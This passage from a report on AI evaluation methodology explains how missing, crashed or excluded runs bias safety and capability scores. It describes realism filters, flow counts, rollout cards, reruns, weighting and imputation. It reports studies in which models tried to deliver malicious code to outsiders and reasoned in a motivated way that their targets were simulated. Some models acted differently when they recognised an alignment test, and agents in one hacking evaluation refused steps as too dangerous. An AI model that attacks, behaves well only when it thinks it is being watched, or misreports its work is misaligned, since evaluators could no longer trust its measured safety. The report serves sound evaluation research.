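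These edits give much stronger evidence about causes than sorting transcripts by content, because the experimenters chose what to change. New evidence changed the model's answers about the maintainer but not its behaviour, so an honest mistake about who was real is unlikely to explain the attack. The explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts. One weakness is that the questions went to separate copies of the model, which may have reasoned differently from the copies doing the task. Five other models also attacked in many runs under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

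Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as an attack went on, without new evidence. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

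If attacking makes a model more likely to say its target is simulated, a realism filter removes attacks more often than harmless runs, and the model looks safer than it is. In the blackmail experiment, dropping the "test" transcripts raised the misalignment rate instead.

### Leaving out a model that suspects a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues applied their own realism filter to a whole model rather than to single transcripts. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. They stated this reason and included the model's results in an appendix.

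They kept it in a larger evaluation of eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises, which recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which the model stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Below 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |

Dropping the runs in the last column would remove about 267 of GPT-6 Astra's 300 runs. It attacked in about 96 of the 300, and the 33 remaining runs could include anywhere from none to all attacks, so the filtered rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. For Mythos 5, dropping up to 10% of runs would leave a rate between 56% and 67%. Keeping all of GPT-6 Astra's runs does not give its rate in real use either, because it was right that the tool results were invented and might act differently on a real network.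 Its unfiltered rate of 32% does measure how often it broke the limits of its instructions in these exercises, since those limits applied whether or not anything was real.

The direction of the error depends on what the model suspects. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack because it expects no harm, which would make the measured misalignment rate too high, but one that recognises a test of its alignment may behave well because it is being tested, making the rate too low. A filter that removes both kinds of transcript under a single label such as "test-aware" makes two opposite corrections at once.

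The size of the correction also depends on how evaluators detect suspicion. Only 2% of Mythos 5's reasoning transcripts mentioned a possible alignment test, but when it was asked afterwards, its answers identified that purpose 45% of the time. If those shares applied to the runs behind its 60% attack rate, excluding the 2% would put the rate between 59% and 61%, while excluding the 45% would put it between 27% and 100%. Neither method measures how much suspicion influenced the model.

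Selecting transcripts by what they mention is easier to defend when the aim is to study individual cases. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, and warns that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Such cases can show that a behaviour is possible when the model doesn't openly mention a test, but not how common the behaviour is.

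Models also suspect during ordinary use that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model said nothing was real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, and Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted a delivery, but these models also recognised the alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

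## Ways to report and correct for missing results

The easiest remedy for missing results is to count them. Medical researchers do this under a guideline called CONSORT, which dates from 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), contains a 30-item checklist and a diagram that tracks participants through each stage of a randomised trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) gives the reason: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The diagram is most useful when a trial loses participants because, as *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* points out, those excluded after allocation are unlikely to resemble the rest.

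### Counting every run

For an AI evaluation, the equivalent count starts with the tasks selected and ends with the runs scored. For the logging test from the earlier examples, it might look like this.

| Stage | Number left | Losses and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written | 300 | |
| Tasks selected | 100 | 185 cut to save money, 15 for unclear instructions |
| Runs started | 1,000 (10 per task) | |
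| Runs in which the model produced output | 960 | 40 provider faults |
| Runs that finished | 915 | 45 container crashes |
| Runs scored | 900 | 15 unreadable judge verdicts |

The harness has to write an entry when each run starts, before anything can fail. If it writes one only when a run ends, it won't record the runs that crash.

Knowing why results are missing also narrows the worst-case bounds. With 18 unsafe runs among the 900 scored, the bounds are 1.8% and 11.8%. The 40 provider faults happened before the model produced any output, so the team can reasonably leave those runs out. A person can also grade the 15 responses that have no readable verdict. If all 15 are safe, only the 45 crashes remain unknown out of 960 runs, and the bounds are 1.9% and 6.6%. This partly answers the complaint about wide bounds, which is also made in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference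 with Missing Data* (2026). If the range is still too wide for a decision, the team needs to repair the harness or find out what happened in the crashed runs.

Even in medicine, these counts are often incomplete. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* found a complete diagram in 64 of 133 trial reports from six major journals, a partial one in 41 and none in 28. The partial diagrams mostly left out eligibility and recruitment. An AI evaluation could easily have the same gap if it carefully accounted for 1,000 runs but didn't explain how 300 tasks were cut to 100.

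Medical trials combine the count with an analysis of everyone assigned to a treatment. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is to divide by the number of runs started on valid tasks. This prevents testers from discarding known outcomes, such as empty patches and refusals, but runs that nobody could score still have no outcome.

Reporting a rate over both scored runs and all runs can also understate unsafe behavior. In the logging test, the unsafe rate is 2.0% over scored runs and 1.8% over all runs. The true rate is 3.8%, so the two figures do not bound it. Reporting both works better for success rates when a lost run is very likely to be a failure. For unsafe acts, the team also needs to report the upper worst-case bound.

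### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues propose that testers publish a "rollout card" with their results so that outsiders can recalculate the score under a different rule, which a flow count doesn't allow. The card contains the record of each run (a "rollout"), including the task, the agent's actions, the files it produced, timing and any failures. The record shows a crash as a change in the run's status, so a crash can't go unlogged as an ordinary software error might.

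The card also lists every rule used to turn the records into a score. Each rule has a "drops manifest", which lists the data the rule reads, the filters it applies and the information it leaves out. If a SWE-bench score covers only submitted patches, for example, the manifest would show that the rule removes runs without a patch. A reader could then put those runs back and recompute the score without running the benchmark again.

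Such recalculations can change conclusions. Masters and colleagues applied different graders to the same stored runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Scores moved by up to 16.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. On simpler tests, where the model writes a single answer, scores differed by about 1 point or less.

A card can't restore results the harness never recorded. It also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a flattering score, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. Readers still have to trust part of the manifest. Software can log which fields a rule reads, but for custom rules, people may have to describe what the score no longer shows.

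### What audits of disclosure found

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66.

One of the five items was a breakdown of failures. For full marks, a paper had to name the types of failure, count each type and link the failures to tasks. Only three of the twelve papers did so, and AgentBench was the one agent benchmark among them. The agent papers averaged 0.31 on this item. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0 because it discussed typical mistakes without counting them.

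These scores measure disclosure, not sound practice. AgentBench got full marks for its breakdown of failures, yet its code computes accuracy only over results with no recorded error. The audit is also small, and one person did all the scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi planned to score fifteen papers and scored twelve, but they name only two that they left out, leaving one unaccounted for.

Zhu and colleagues found similar results with a larger checklist. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, none met every reporting criterion, and eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

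### Rerunning failed runs

A rerun produces a real result instead of an estimate, but testers need to decide in advance which failures qualify and how many extra attempts to allow. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how language models update probabilities, the harness resends the same prompt once if a response is cut off or the parser can't read it. If that also fails, the result counts as missing. The researchers revised their parser after seeing the kinds of formatting error in trial data, without looking at any of the probabilities. They also replaced the remaining missing values with the ones least favourable to their conclusion and checked whether it still held.

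Limiting the number of reruns also limits the bias. For the agent that succeeds in 40% of attempts and crashes in 20%, unlimited reruns gave a score of 50%. One rerun per crash gives 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 48%, with 4% of results still missing. That score is close to the correct 50% if outside faults caused the crashes, but 8 points above the correct 40% if the agent caused them. The rerun rule therefore has to depend on the cause of the crash, and testers should keep the record of the first attempt.

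Without a fixed rule for when to rerun, reruns can raise a score even when nothing went wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 sound runs, and a tester reruns 20 failures that look odd. If each rerun has a 40% chance of success, about 8 will succeed, and the score will rise to about 48%. For the score to be fair, the tester would also have to rerun successes that look odd.

### Weighting the runs that remain

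When reruns are too expensive or no longer possible, testers can give more weight to the kinds of run that were most often lost. In inverse-probability weighting, each kept run counts as 1/π runs, where π is its chance of being kept. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which traces the method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, applies it to evaluations in which people have rated only some of the items. If y is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, the estimated rate is

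Σ(y/π) / Σ(1/π)

Suppose a test has 600 runs on short tasks and 400 on long ones, and crashes remove 10% of the short runs and 50% of the long ones.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 600 | 400 |
| Runs kept | 540 | 200 |
| Weight of each kept run | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Unsafe runs among those kept | 27 | 40 |
| Unsafe runs after weighting | 30 | 80 |

Of the 740 kept runs, 67 (9.1%) are unsafe. Weighting raises the estimate to 110 out of 1,000 (11.0%). This estimate is right if crashed runs were unsafe as often as finished runs of the same length.

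Now suppose the long runs often crashed because the agent had killed a program that the container needed, and 120 of the 200 lost long runs were unsafe. The full rate is then 19.0%, but weighting still gives 11.0% because the kept runs and the crash rates have not changed. The correct weights for long runs would be 1.5 for a safe run and 4 for an unsafe one, but the team couldn't calculate them without knowing what happened in the lost runs.

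Weighting also becomes unstable when very few runs of some kind survive. If only 4 of the 400 long runs had finished, each would stand for 100 runs, and one unsafe act would move the overall rate by 10 points. If none had finished, there would be no long runs to weight.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, shows that weighting may make little difference. In one experiment, failed calls to model providers left about 28% of results missing, and statistical tests suggested that the losses were not completely random. The main finding was a large fall in one measure of failure between two test conditions.

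| Treatment of missing results | Fall in the failure measure |
|---|---|
| Left out | 72.9% |
| Counted as incorrect | 55.5% |
| Corrected by weighting | 72.9% |
| Allowed to depend moderately on the unseen result | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The first and third rows agree, but this is only weak reassurance because weighting can't correct for anything the team did not observe. The direction of the effect is fairly secure because it is the same in every row, but its size is uncertain.

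### Filling in the gaps

In multiple imputation, analysts fill in each missing result with a plausible value drawn from a statistical model, and repeat this several times to get several complete datasets. They analyse each one and average the estimates. The variance of the final estimate is

W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where M is the number of datasets, W is the average variance within them and B is the variance between their estimates. The second term accounts for uncertainty about the missing values, which filling each gap only once would hide.

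Like weighting, standard multiple imputation requires results to be at least missing at random, as *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) explains. If the imputation model uses only the length of each task, it will mark about 20% of the crashed long runs as unsafe and produce the same 11.0%. It can do much better if partial transcripts survive.

Suppose these show which agents had listed the computer's running programs before the crash. Agents had done this in 50 of the 200 long runs that finished, and 35 of those 50 runs were unsafe, compared with 5 of the other 150. Agents had also done it in 160 of the 200 runs that crashed. The model would then mark about 113 of the crashed runs as unsafe (70% of 160 plus 3% of 40), for an overall rate of 18.3%, close to the true 19.0%. Weighting by the same information would give the same answer, so the extra information matters more than the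 choice of method.

Analysts can also combine weighting and imputation. In an experiment on a disaster-preparedness survey, *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used weighting for respondents who had skipped at least half of a block of questions and five imputations for isolated gaps. To compare methods, the researchers deleted answers from 189 respondents under known rules and tried to recover them. AI evaluators could similarly hide finished runs to imitate crashes and check whether their correction restores the known rate. This would test the correction only against the kinds of crash they had thought of.

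### Reading transcripts before excluding runs

Reading whatever logs remain from failed runs can replace assumptions about those runs with evidence. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, METR and other organisations. The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, refine the question, build a scanner (an automated method for finding patterns in logs), check it against human labels and use the results.

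In their worked example, models did worse than expected on hacking challenges. The team read transcripts and found that some agents had refused key steps as too dangerous and others had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the team built a scanner that used a language model to sort the runs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The scanner agreed with human labels on 99.0% of a sample of 400. The team could then rerun the refused tasks instead of treating refusals as a lack of ability.

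But before any of this, the team removed empty and incomplete runs. A blocked request can leave an empty transcript, and an agent that breaks its container leaves an incomplete one, so a review meant to explain failures should include these runs or at least report how many there were.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to look for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer while following an airline's written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average chance of succeeding five times in a row was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the remaining 25. They conclude that the original test under-elicited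 performance by nearly 50%, meaning it showed only about half of what the agents could do.

Many of the faults are clear, such as a customer whose name differs between the instructions and the database. But the method could hardly have lowered the score, because the team began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and its published rubric for AI judges applies only to failed runs. The two averages imply that agents scored 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing any 25 tasks could have raised the average to at most 41.6%, so the increase to 40.0% is almost the largest possible. Some of the removed tasks may have been sound but hard.

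A review of failures, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, misses tasks that are too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline are deliberately impossible, and that an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%. By the same logic, a run that crashed before the agent acted could count as a success.

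Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. In a separate check, Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the team's list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and GPT-5 flagged 35, so removing every task GPT-5 flagged would have left 15 in the benchmark.

### Reviewers who know the scores

These disagreements leave room for selective exclusion. Suppose two models each succeed in 40 of 100 runs, and each has 10 failures with a doubtful cause. If a reviewer attributes the first model's doubtful failures to the test and excludes them, but counts the second model's as real failures, the first model scores 40 out of 90, or 44.4%, and the second scores 40 out of 100, or 40.0%. This can happen even if each decision is defensible and the reviewer doesn't intend to favour either model.

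Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters ideally not know the scanner's verdicts or what result the researchers expect, and that researchers who label transcripts themselves randomise the order. When reviewers decide which runs to exclude, it would also help to hide the score and the model's name from them and to mix in successful runs. Blinding has limits, since a transcript often makes it obvious whether the agent succeeded. Publishing the score with and without the excluded runs lets readers see how much it depends on the reviewer's judgement.

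### Cost, confidential tests and broken tasks

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reading transcripts of a million tokens is expensive, and that a team with a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs. But extra runs don't help if the harness keeps losing the same kind of run. Reading a random sample of the lost runs can be enough. In the weighting example, reading 30 of the 200 crashed long runs would estimate their unsafe rate to within about 18 points. Because those runs are a fifth of the total, this adds only about 3.5 points of uncertainty to the overall rate, much less than the 8-point error left by weighting.

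Developers also have good reasons not to publish full transcripts. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, personal data or dangerous instructions, and future models could learn the test answers from them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Developers can use a rollout card to state what they withheld and why. A flow count reveals almost nothing about the test's content, so confidentiality is a poor reason to leave the count out.

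Evaluators who count every run should still remove a broken task for every model and list it on its own line in the flow count. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. That is the largest drop that 13 of 46 tasks could cause, so the usual effect is probably smaller. When an outside service is interrupted, Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation and telling the user, which is sensible for a short test but wasteful for one that takes days.

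### What evaluators had adopted by late 2026

Official guidance now covers some of these measures. In January 2026, the US government published draft voluntary practices for automated benchmarks and invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of both models and judges, sort failures into categories, and document problems and whether they require a rerun. The guidance also describes writing down and approving experiments before testing as best practice.

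The network's guidance is mainly about capability tests. It does not cover tests of how models tend to behave, tests of safeguards, or the interpretation of results. The network leaves the special problems of agents to other documents, though it notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. Missing results can do the most to hide unsafe behaviour in these areas.

Some evaluators have gone further in their own work. *MIRROR* and *Hearsay or Fact?* both specify how their conclusions would change under unfavourable assumptions about missing data. Kirgis and colleagues report that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench (which tests agents that work through typed commands) have begun to release logs with their scores. Masters and colleagues have published 21 rollout-card exports, but they made these themselves to demonstrate the idea. Their April 2026 audit of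 50 repositories found that evaluation software has been slower to change.
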